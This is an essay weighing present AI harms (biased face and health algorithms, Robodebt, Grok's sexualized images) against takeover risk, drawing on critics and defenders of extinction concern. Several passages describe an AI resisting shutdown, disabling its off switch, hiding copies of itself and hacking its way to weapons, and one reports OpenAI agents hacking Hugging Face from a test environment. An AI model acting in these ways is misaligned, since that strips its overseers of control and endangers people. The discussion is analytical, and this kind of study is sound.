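Many people who want to put present harms first also think AI catastrophe is nonsense, but their case does not depend on that. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google forced out in 2020, told Duran (2026) that she has to keep explaining to the press that "magical machine gods don't exist". Emily Bender, a linguist and her co-author on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, is just as dismissive. When Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of the AI companies, hosted a panel on AI's existential threat, Bender and Hanna (2026) called it part of his "descent into doomerism" in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*.

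Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, gives an argument that works even if catastrophe is possible. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes an interview in which she points out that AI already threatens or damages the lives of low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. Waiting for a threat that also covers "the most privileged person in the entire world", she says, implies that harm to everyone else doesn't matter until it reaches that person.

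This is an argument against postponing rules on biased software until researchers have settled whether AI could cause human extinction. Few people openly propose such a delay, but a government could easily cause one by neglect.

### Harms that researchers have measured

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, which gave them a better balance of skin tones than existing test sets had. Overall, the programs got between 88 and 94 percent of the faces right. But they were wrong about at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, compared with 20.8 to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

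A wrong guess about a person's sex does little harm, but police use related software to identify suspects, where a mistake can do more. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches, after a facial recognition program wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a frame of security video.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), the physician Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a more consequential program, which American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program gave each patient a risk score, and patients in the top 3 percent qualified automatically. The researchers compared the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital with their medical records. At the cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients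 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify.

The program's designers trained it to predict what a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was, and did not give it data on race. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. Because the program predicted costs accurately, it reproduced that gap. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

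Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used much simpler software. To find welfare recipients who had failed to declare income, it took a person's annual earnings from the tax office and spread them evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The scheme divides the A$26,000 total into A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing. It then treats the benefits as overpaid and demands repayment, and the student has to prove the debt is wrong.

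The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people in this way. A royal commission, which heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The sums could have been done on a pocket calculator, and some people would hesitate to call the system AI. For Gebru's side, this shows that a system doesn't need to be intelligent to ruin people if officials trust it without checking.

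A more recent case does depend on new abilities. Around the end of 2025, users of X discovered that its chatbot Grok would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualized, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. These figures depend on the sample and on the group's judgment of what counted as sexualized, but even a large error would leave many victims.

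Other harms come from building AI, before anyone uses it. The journalist Karen Hao told Democracy Now! (2026) about the exploitation of workers in Kenya and attempts to take huge amounts of fresh water from communities in Chile.

The Robodebt evidence is stronger than the rest because the scheme's victims can show the letters they received and the money they paid. *Gender Shades* measured errors in a test, and Obermeyer and colleagues measured who qualified for help but not how many people got sicker without it. Still, in each case people could count something that had already happened, which nobody can do for an AI takeover.

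### Laws that already apply

Gebru thinks AI companies want to avoid existing law. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that they market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when people should be discussing faulty products, and that they lobby for "self-policing" so that courts can't hold them liable. If a language model is a product like any other, the rules on negligence, fraud, discrimination and copyright already cover it. Four US agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, took this view in April 2023, declaring that their existing powers extended to automated systems.

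The courts have provided some remedies. Australia's Federal Court declared a Robodebt debt invalid in 2019, after which the government began refunding the money, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Williams sued Detroit, which settled in 2024 for $300,000 and barred arrests based on facial recognition alone. Also in September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies of their work. The lawyer Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, counts 142 US copyright suits over generative AI and represents plaintiffs in eight of them. He complains that science-fiction scenarios don't suggest any realistic policy change. A judge in a copyright case can identify what the plaintiff lost and what the defendant should have done, which nobody can yet do for a misaligned superintelligence.

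But the remedies are slower and patchier than the argument implies. Robodebt had been running for about four years before the court ruled. The law is also poorly suited to unintended disparities, which two of these studies found. Ryan Calo worried in 2015 about "victims without perpetrators". The American doctrine of disparate impact partly addresses this problem by letting people challenge a practice for its unequal effects without proving a motive, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority.

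Embarrassment led companies to fix the programs tested in *Gender Shades*. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested them again in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three companies the first paper had named. Amazon's program, which the first paper had not named, still misclassified 31 percent of these women. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the health algorithm's manufacturer to cut its bias by 84 percent in a trial version that predicted illness as well as cost. No court had ordered either change. To address sexual deepfakes, however, Congress had to pass a new law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025.

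Some critics of AI doom are pessimistic about enforcement. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) argues that the regulators who are supposed to protect the public no longer function, and calls the press's obsession with doomsday a misdirection from this "much deadlier reality". Butterick notes that in September 2026 the US government sided with the AI companies in a copyright case. If Bode is right, the remedies for known harms are also known, but nobody in power wants to apply them, and ending talk of extinction would not make the regulators function again.

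The journalist Sirota (2026) also argues from existing law, but he applies it to dramatic risks as well as mundane ones. He thinks liability laws have limited dangerous technologies before and could later keep AI from getting out of control, if politicians bought by the industry don't block them. The deterrent effect of liability has an upper limit, though, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. A company worth $500 billion would lose the same amount from an accident that causes $500 billion in damage as from one that causes a hundred times more, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Liability would still make companies more careful about smaller accidents, and some of the same precautions might prevent larger ones.

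### Who gains from the warnings

The argument that drew the most attention in 2026 is about the people who give the warnings. In an essay republished by The Wire, Calo discussed the extinction statement of May 2023. He wrote that he knew many of the signatories and thought most were sincere, but he still asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and he gave two reasons.

Calo's first reason is that warning about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than fixing the product it sells. Correcting errors and bias takes staff and money, and shareholders dislike the expense. Action against extinction, Calo predicted, would consist of white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. His other reason is that "doomsaying is great marketing". If AI could end the human race, a business that doesn't adopt it will fear being left behind, and a government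 may decide that it can't let China get there first. Serazio made the marketing point again in Fortune, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Richard Seymour added, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), that insiders who issue these warnings present their own work as supremely important and in need of enormous investment.

Calo also thought that talk of extinction "elevates the status of the people closest to AI". If the danger lies inside systems that only a few companies can build, those companies' employees become the natural experts on it, and a lawyer or a nurse who knows what a faulty algorithm does to people has less to contribute. The AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, traces this problem further back, arguing that a few dominant firms have shaped the whole field since about 2012 because they control the computing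 power, data and talent that the prevailing way of doing research requires. These companies may know less about the danger than their status suggests. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk was when the New York City Council held a hearing in October 2026.

This can easily lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the companies it is meant to restrain. Suppose a safety law requires every developer to pay for a $10 million audit. A company with billions in revenue has little trouble paying, but a start-up may have to close, and the law then protects the big company from competition. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng (2025), who works in the industry, accuses companies that train large models of pushing governments to burden their competitors, including developers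 of models that anyone may download.

People with opposite aims make the charge. Gebru wants courts to hold the companies liable. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, does not support strict rules, but he uses the same words against Anthropic, according to a September broadcast on TPT. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that fear of superintelligence is making the technology more concentrated and less transparent. Matt Stoller, a critic of monopolies, thinks the more immediate danger is that the people who build AI will decide how it is governed (*Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, 2026). These critics can't all be right about what the companies want, and Sacks has investments that may influence his view.

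### Alexander's reply

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander responded to all the accusations of a corporate motive in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He says that many debates about AI are hard to resolve but this one isn't, because all the stories about such a motive are "clearly false".

Alexander begins with people who have nothing to sell. A 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, and Jacob Coxon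 probably gave up millions at Anthropic. Yann LeCun, the only 2018 Turing Award winner who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

The survey is good evidence against the idea that companies invented the fear. It doesn't quite support Alexander's stronger claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, since he gives a single figure for everybody rather than comparing the two groups. It also doesn't show that the researchers are right, since people who write good machine learning papers aren't necessarily good forecasters. But LeCun's case makes it harder to judge a claim by the claimant's interests, because people who sell AI can also profit from telling customers and regulators that it's safe.

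Alexander then shows that the executives' fear is older than their companies. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, who was not working in technology at the time, debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of AI catastrophe, in an exchange whose record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, Amodei worried on a podcast about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate. The same year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win. Given that focus, Brockman should have been the first to see the value of talking about catastrophe if it were a sales technique.

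Finally, Alexander argues that these plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real. The market reaction lends his argument some support. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports that on September 14, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, Nvidia fell 3.3 percent, AMD 4 percent, and Micron and Sandisk about 5 percent. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq lost 147 points that day.

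That is weaker evidence than it looks. The companies whose shares fell mostly make chips and memory, and they would lose sales if AI development slowed. Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet gone public, so they had no share price to fall. And investors were reacting to a proposed slowdown, whereas the hype theory is about warnings that don't commit a company to anything. A better objection to the theory is that a company which says it may lose control of its product is advertising a serious defect. Customers want powerful software, but they also want it to do as they ask.

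The industry's lobbying does not fit the capture theory well. Platformer reports that Meta has created four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. When California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in 2024, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. If the industry were using fear of extinction to get itself regulated, it would presumably have welcomed the bill. Anthropic was more favorable, so the theory may fit one company better than the rest. But then the theory's proponents need to say which company wanted which rule and how that rule would hurt its rivals.

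Gebru's version is harder to test. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been "amping up this rhetoric" because they were about to sell shares to the public and wanted defense contracts, but then said they were using it "as an excuse not to IPO". If her theory fits whether or not the companies sell shares, neither outcome is evidence for it.

### A sincere warning can still be convenient

Alexander's reply refutes the claim of a conspiracy, but several of the critics never made that claim. Calo thought most of the signatories meant what they said. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, says that the people at Anthropic are convinced of the danger and that this "isn't just marketing hype", but that their belief is no reason for the rest of us to share it. Lennard argues that the warnings are convenient, whatever the motive behind them.

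Gebru doesn't dispute that the fear is old, either. She remembers asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He answered, she says, that only AI could kill every single human. She objects to the message she hears behind the warnings, that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. If anything, Amodei's record from 2013 fits that objection, since he feared a race to build dangerous AI and went on to found one of the companies in it.

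Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a similar criticism without denying the danger. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he attacks an approach that Alexander wants to keep available, in which the more careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can and use the lead to make it safe. Buterin thinks Alexander is trying hard to do the right thing, but he considers the plan functionally the same as the openly domineering one he hears from other people in American technology. Both rest on the reasoning that AI is dangerous, that we are the good guys and that we should therefore go faster. On this view, sincere fear may even be more useful to a company than fake fear, because employees who believe they are saving the world will work hard to win.

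So the warnings can still give the people who issue them influence over the rules, as the critics say. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House on September 29, 2026. Gebru's phrase "self-regulation" describes that fairly well. The signing doesn't prove that talk of extinction led to voluntary standards, because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed too, and industries that never mention extinction also prefer voluntary standards.

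The sensible response to a conflict of interest is to get advice from someone who doesn't have one. In the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but he doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it either. This argument is stronger if the risk is real, because someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has more reason than anyone else to keep its makers from writing the safety rules.

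### Acting on present harms and ignoring other risks

The documented cases create a strong duty to act. People have already been harmed, much is known about how it happened, and in several cases the repair was cheap. A hospital that uses a program like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have no excuse for keeping it even if the chance of an AI takeover were 50 percent.

For the same reason, the duty doesn't determine what we should do about the takeover. To justify ignoring it, proponents still have to show either that the risk is negligible, as Gebru believes, or that attending to it takes resources away from present victims. Calo argues the latter. He says that we could attend to both in theory, but that "in practice, money and attention are finite", and he points out that the 2023 statement used the word "priority". His argument depends on how budgets and politics work, which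 cases like Robodebt can't settle.

The argument from known remedies may even weaken his case. If the laws already exist but aren't enforced, then addressing present harms mainly takes inspectors, lawyers and judges, and politicians willing to back them. Few of those people would otherwise be researching misalignment. The two causes more plausibly compete when both need the same scarce thing, such as a new act of Congress or a minister's time.

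There is also a moral reason to put present victims first, even when a larger, less certain danger has the greater expected harm. Whittaker comes close to arguing this. The people who have gained least from AI are already being hurt by its mistakes, and it seems unfair to ask them to wait while richer people protect themselves against something that may never happen. This can justify giving present harms the first share of money and attention, but not all of it. The people Whittaker lists would die in an extinction too, and in most lesser catastrophes they would probably suffer first, since they have the least protection.

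## The case that dramatic scenarios are too unlikely to plan for

If an AI takeover is improbable enough, nobody has to weigh it against the people AI is hurting now. Swoboda and colleagues break the usual argument for expecting a takeover into five steps:

1. People can't specify exactly what they want an AI to do. King Midas got the golden touch he asked for, then found he couldn't eat.
2. Whatever goal the AI ends up with, it will probably also try to stay switched on, gain resources, improve its own abilities and keep its goal as it is.
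3. By improving itself, it may quickly become far more intelligent than people.
4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it or shut it down, it resists.
5. It can plan, persuade and predict human behavior so well that it wins.

Critics have attacked different steps, and their choice determines how much danger they still have to accept.

### Intelligence without ambition

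Zador and LeCun doubt that an AI would seek power at all. Besides their point about evolution, they link the urge to dominate to testosterone more than to intelligence. Female Asian elephants, for example, live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates.

Even if all of this is true, an AI might still seek power because of instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described the idea in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2014. The idea distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. An elephant with no interest in rank still needs water, and may push others aside to reach it. Similarly, an AI whose only final goal is to maximize clicks on a website would get fewer clicks if engineers gave it a different goal, so it has a reason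 to stop them.

A robot has more reason to disable its off switch the longer its job takes. In Russell's coffee example, with LeCun's amendment, the robot disables the switch only if the chance p that someone will use it is greater than the penalty for harming people. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance in any hour that someone switches the robot off. Then p is 0.01 for a one-hour errand and 1 − 0.99^500, or about 0.993, for a 500-hour project. With a penalty of 0.5, the robot leaves the switch alone on the errand and disables it on the project. A penalty of 1 would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop the robot from copying its software to another computer, which harms nobody, so the designers would have to think of that too.

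The reply assumes that the AI has long-term goals. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assume that nobody can soon build a superintelligent AI without giving it such goals, and barely argue for this. A system that only answered questions honestly would have little use for more computers, and Zador and LeCun might well be right about such a system. But customers will also pay for AI agents that work on a task for days, and longer tasks give these agents more reason to avoid interruption.

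An AI that has a reason to seize power won't necessarily act on it. Most people could sometimes gain from stealing but don't, because they care about other things and might get caught. Instrumental convergence shows that an AI without ambition could still be dangerous, but not how likely that is.

### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, expressed doubts about AI doomsday in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that people who fear AI build a chain of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander, frustrated by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate.

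In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined a debate because such debates "are a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". His first example was an AI built to make paperclips that uses human bodies as raw material.

He also objected to how people who fear AI think about intelligence. He says they imagine it as a quantity of power that rises from animals to dull people, clever people and AI, and ends in omniscience. Pinker thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that getting better at one kind of problem doesn't enable it to solve other kinds. He also thinks it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

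Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied on October 6 that he didn't need a theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point one of these models will pass us. He then listed the occasions on which, by his account, Pinker had expected progress to stall:

- In 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker already found it implausible that AI would get more intelligent.
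- In 2022, he took part in a debate about why GPT-3 failed at problems such as adding one trophy to two trophies on a table. Alexander expected larger models to solve them, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 did.
- In 2023, he noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

By October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for the flow of fluids.

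Alexander also argued that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. The AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. He accepted that progress would level off eventually, but saw no reason it should do so just below human ability.

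This record counts heavily against Pinker's sense of what AI can't do. The 2023 remark is the vaguest of the three, since whether something improves exponentially depends on how it's measured, but the trophies are hard to explain away. His point about experiment holds up better. An AI can find and check a proof on a computer, but to learn how a new pathogen affects people it would need evidence from living things, which take time to fall ill however clever the observer is. That might slow an AI down a lot without stopping it, because it can also read the results of experiments people have already done. An AI also wouldn't have to be omniscient to be dangerous. It might only have to be better than us at planning, persuasion and hacking, and it could be good at those even if it were bad at everything else.

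Pinker (2026) answered at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* on November 23. He begins with one ending of "AI 2027", an April 2025 forecast that Alexander helped write. In it, an AI spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then releases a dozen biological weapons, which silently infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. Pinker points out that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, which makes it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028.

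Pinker calls probability estimates for AI catastrophe "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard of the exchange. Josh Marshall had made a similar complaint in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, that people in the industry put probabilities on things they have no framework for estimating. They're right that there are no past AI takeovers to count. But the same objection applies to low estimates. If nobody can put a probability on extinction, Pinker can't know that it is too small to matter.

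His older complaint about chains of assumptions is easier to put into numbers. Suppose each of the five steps toward a takeover has a 50 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. If each step has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, which is the top of Alexander's range. So two people can differ tenfold about the outcome while differing much less about each step. The calculation covers only one route to disaster, and any other route, such as a terrorist using AI to make a plague, adds to the total risk.

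Pinker and Alexander are closer in practice than their odds suggest. Robbins observes that both consider AI dangerous and want regulation but not a ban. Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they cause, while Alexander wants limits on computing power, which make more sense if a model's ability alone makes it dangerous.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to change a great deal, but over decades, even if it becomes far more capable, because a technology has to pass through several stages and each can only go so fast. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and businesses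 then have to adopt the products and change how they work. A model that diagnoses illness better than doctors do won't help many patients until hospitals have tested it, trained their staff and settled who is liable for its mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. Capability is what an AI can do, while power is the ability to change the world, which depends partly on what people let the AI control. A brilliant adviser with no money and no access to the building can do only limited damage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organizations, and think controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work. They reject the idea of a sudden takeoff and consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

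AI capabilities have since grown very fast. Vitalik Buterin remarks that we have gone from dealing with chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits that proof to Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge. He reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

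Narayanan and Kapoor were forecasting how fast AI would spread through the economy, and they describe a future in which it is far more advanced than in 2025, so these results don't refute them. But the results do bear on the claim about control. Nobody could read 17.4 million lines, but Lean could check them. So people can control work they don't fully understand if they have a reliable way to check it, as they do in mathematics but not in military planning or business strategy.

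Slow adoption also protects people only partly. It can delay harms such as an AI misdiagnosing a hospital's patients, but a criminal can use AI to break into the hospital's computers even if the hospital has never bought any. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so no customer had to adopt anything first. An AI company can also use its newest model for AI research as soon as it is ready. Buterin describes a school of thought that expects AI to cause huge problems for cybersecurity, biosecurity and politics very soon, even though society needs much more time to adapt.

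Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. Even if they are right about the median, a 10 percent chance of something much worse would be worth planning for, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Narayanan and Kapoor do want to plan for catastrophes, by making society more resilient. They object to drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control, because they think such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

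In November 2025 they narrowed the dispute in a joint essay with some of the people who wrote "AI 2027". Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until a much stronger form of general intelligence arrived, and that such a system, if it came soon, would not be normal. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when such a system will arrive, and new models could change the answer.

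A normal technology can be terrible for some people. Buterin points out that in the 19th century, people outside Europe suffered because their opponents had industrialized and they had not. An AI revolution on the scale of the Industrial Revolution could ruin whole countries without any machine acting on its own.

### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (July 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked what would have to happen before a rogue AI could kill everyone. They started with biology, where one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the climate or habitat. Superior intelligence isn't the deciding factor. The spread of plants probably helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian period, and many of the species that died out were likely more intelligent than plants.

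They argue that AI can't yet do any of these things to us. It doesn't compete with us for resources, because we supply its electricity and chips. To manage without us, it would need fully automated mines, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data-center construction, and robotics is developing much more slowly than software. Until AI has all of these, they think, a superintelligence would want to preserve us because it would need us, much as we need the plants that produce our oxygen. It can't hunt us unless it controls weapons of mass destruction, and it can't wreck the climate on its own, since "data centers do not build themselves". They call these obstacles "natural checkpoints" because they would give people a chance to see the danger coming and step in.

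Others have made the same point more briefly. Pinker wrote in his book that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk himself, mostly from malicious use.) Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

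1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, the loss of control over the resources it needs, a fully automated economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people are able to prevent the catastrophe.

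The conclusion is only that people can prevent such a disaster. Dismissing the risk requires the further claim that they will, and people have failed to prevent many wars that they could have prevented.

Swoboda and colleagues see little hope in the checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence. It could make money on financial markets, deceive people with deepfakes, and gain access to weapons by hacking. It could also hide copies of itself, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. They find the decision whether to build it a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognize the danger in time, and everyone would have to agree to stop. Models have gained abilities that nobody predicted, their developers understand little about how they work, and competition encourages companies to play down the risk. No leading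 lab joined the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. In September 2026 the heads of the biggest labs called for a slower pace, so they can at least recognize a checkpoint, though stopping at one is harder.

Some of this pessimism follows from the definition, since a system that far exceeds people at almost everything will also be better at fighting over an off switch. An off switch might still work well against a weaker system. A system that succeeds on the stock market would also still need years and a lot of workers to build a chip factory. The ending of "AI 2027" is consistent with this limit, since the AI there kills people only after it has spread its own factories across the prairies.

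Pinker and Alexander disagree about whether AI's dependence on people will last. Robbins reports that Pinker sees its need for human-made chips and electricity as insurance, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power. Each step of automation is profitable, so a company may not stop at any of them to consider whether to go on. An AI that needs people also has a reason to keep them alive but not to leave them in charge, just as factory owners need workers but rarely take orders from them. AI's dependence on people is therefore a stronger argument against extinction than against takeover.

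Several checkpoints are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose there are four, and each has an 80 percent chance of stopping a dangerous system. If they fail independently, the system has a 0.2^4, or 0.16 percent, chance of getting past all four. But if a race between companies leads people to ignore either all four checkpoints or none, the chance is 20 percent.

### Killing every last person

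Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, doubts that even a hostile superintelligence could kill every human. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) responds to Coxon's television interview of that September. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines are superintelligent, that they want to take over and that nobody can unplug them. He argues that someone still has to explain how this leads to everyone's death, and says he has never seen anyone who predicts extinction do so with sophistication. He adds that they seem to know nothing about how war works, though they are imagining the biggest war ever.

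Even a plague that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, some of them on remote islands or at polar stations. Killing the survivors would be a separate problem, so "AI 2027" includes drones that hunt down preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) cites a study of extinction scenarios by the research organization RAND. The researchers couldn't show in any scenario that AI could definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but they couldn't rule it out either. Hamiel complains that nobody ever rules destruction out, and that "doomers" then exaggerate the tiny probability that remains. He advises people to ask anyone who predicts extinction how it would happen, and he dismisses the answer that a superintelligence will figure it out as "magic, not technology".

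Critics who demand a detailed scenario and then call the details far-fetched are being a little unfair, because no scenario could pass that test. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing without being able to name the moves, and any particular list of moves would almost certainly be wrong. But the comparison assumes that the grandmaster has a way to win. A grandmaster with only a king left can't checkmate anyone, and killing everyone may be too hard for an AI, at least for now.

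Even if Marcus is right, most of the danger remains. If the 800,000 survivors never rebuilt civilization, the plague would still be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, and so would permanent rule by machines. Hamiel, who calls Coxon's prediction "absolutely preposterous", says that being disempowered is quite different from being dead, and puts the chance of disempowerment above zero. Marcus had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book the year before in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, where his verdict was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." His first reaction to Coxon, quoted by Talking Points Memo, was that Coxon exaggerated what AI would do anytime soon but gave a plausible account of dangerous thinking inside the labs.

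### How unlikely is too unlikely?

None of these critics denies that AI could do enormous harm:

| | What they think unlikely | What they still accept |
|---|---|---|
| Zador and LeCun | AI that decides to take over | New modes of warfare, at worst a world war between robot armies |
| Pinker | Most extinction scenarios | Real dangers that need regulation |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Sudden takeoff and loss of control | Accidents, arms races, misuse and other catastrophic risks |
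| Richards and colleagues | Extinction by a rogue superintelligence | Mass death, potentially of millions, from misused or flawed AI |
| Marcus | The death of every human anytime soon | Many real risks, including a dangerous concentration of power |

Marcus's argument is only about extinction. Richards and colleagues also focus on extinction, though their checkpoints would make a takeover harder too. Zador and LeCun, and Narayanan and Kapoor, go further and doubt that AI will escape human control. But no argument in the table gives a reason to think a person couldn't use AI to start a plague that kills a billion people.

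Richards and colleagues come closest to saying how improbable a danger must be before governments can give it a low priority. They compare the fear of extinction by AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that everyone should believe in God because the punishment for being wrong is infinite. If the harm is infinite, any probability above zero outweighs everything else, which can't be how we set priorities. They oppose making extinction from AI a global priority, but they don't want to end research on it. As an example of a sensible attitude, they cite the world's relatively low spending on the threat of a large asteroid. Yet governments do plan for that threat. NASA tracks asteroids that come near the Earth, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into one to test whether the impact could change its course, which it did.

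## The case for giving extreme risks priority

People who want to give extreme AI risks priority think an unlikely disaster can be worth preparing for, just as governments plan for asteroids. They multiply the size of a harm by its probability to get an expected loss, which lets them compare an unlikely disaster with a certain one. If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today, the expected loss is 80 million deaths, roughly the number of people who died in the Second World War.

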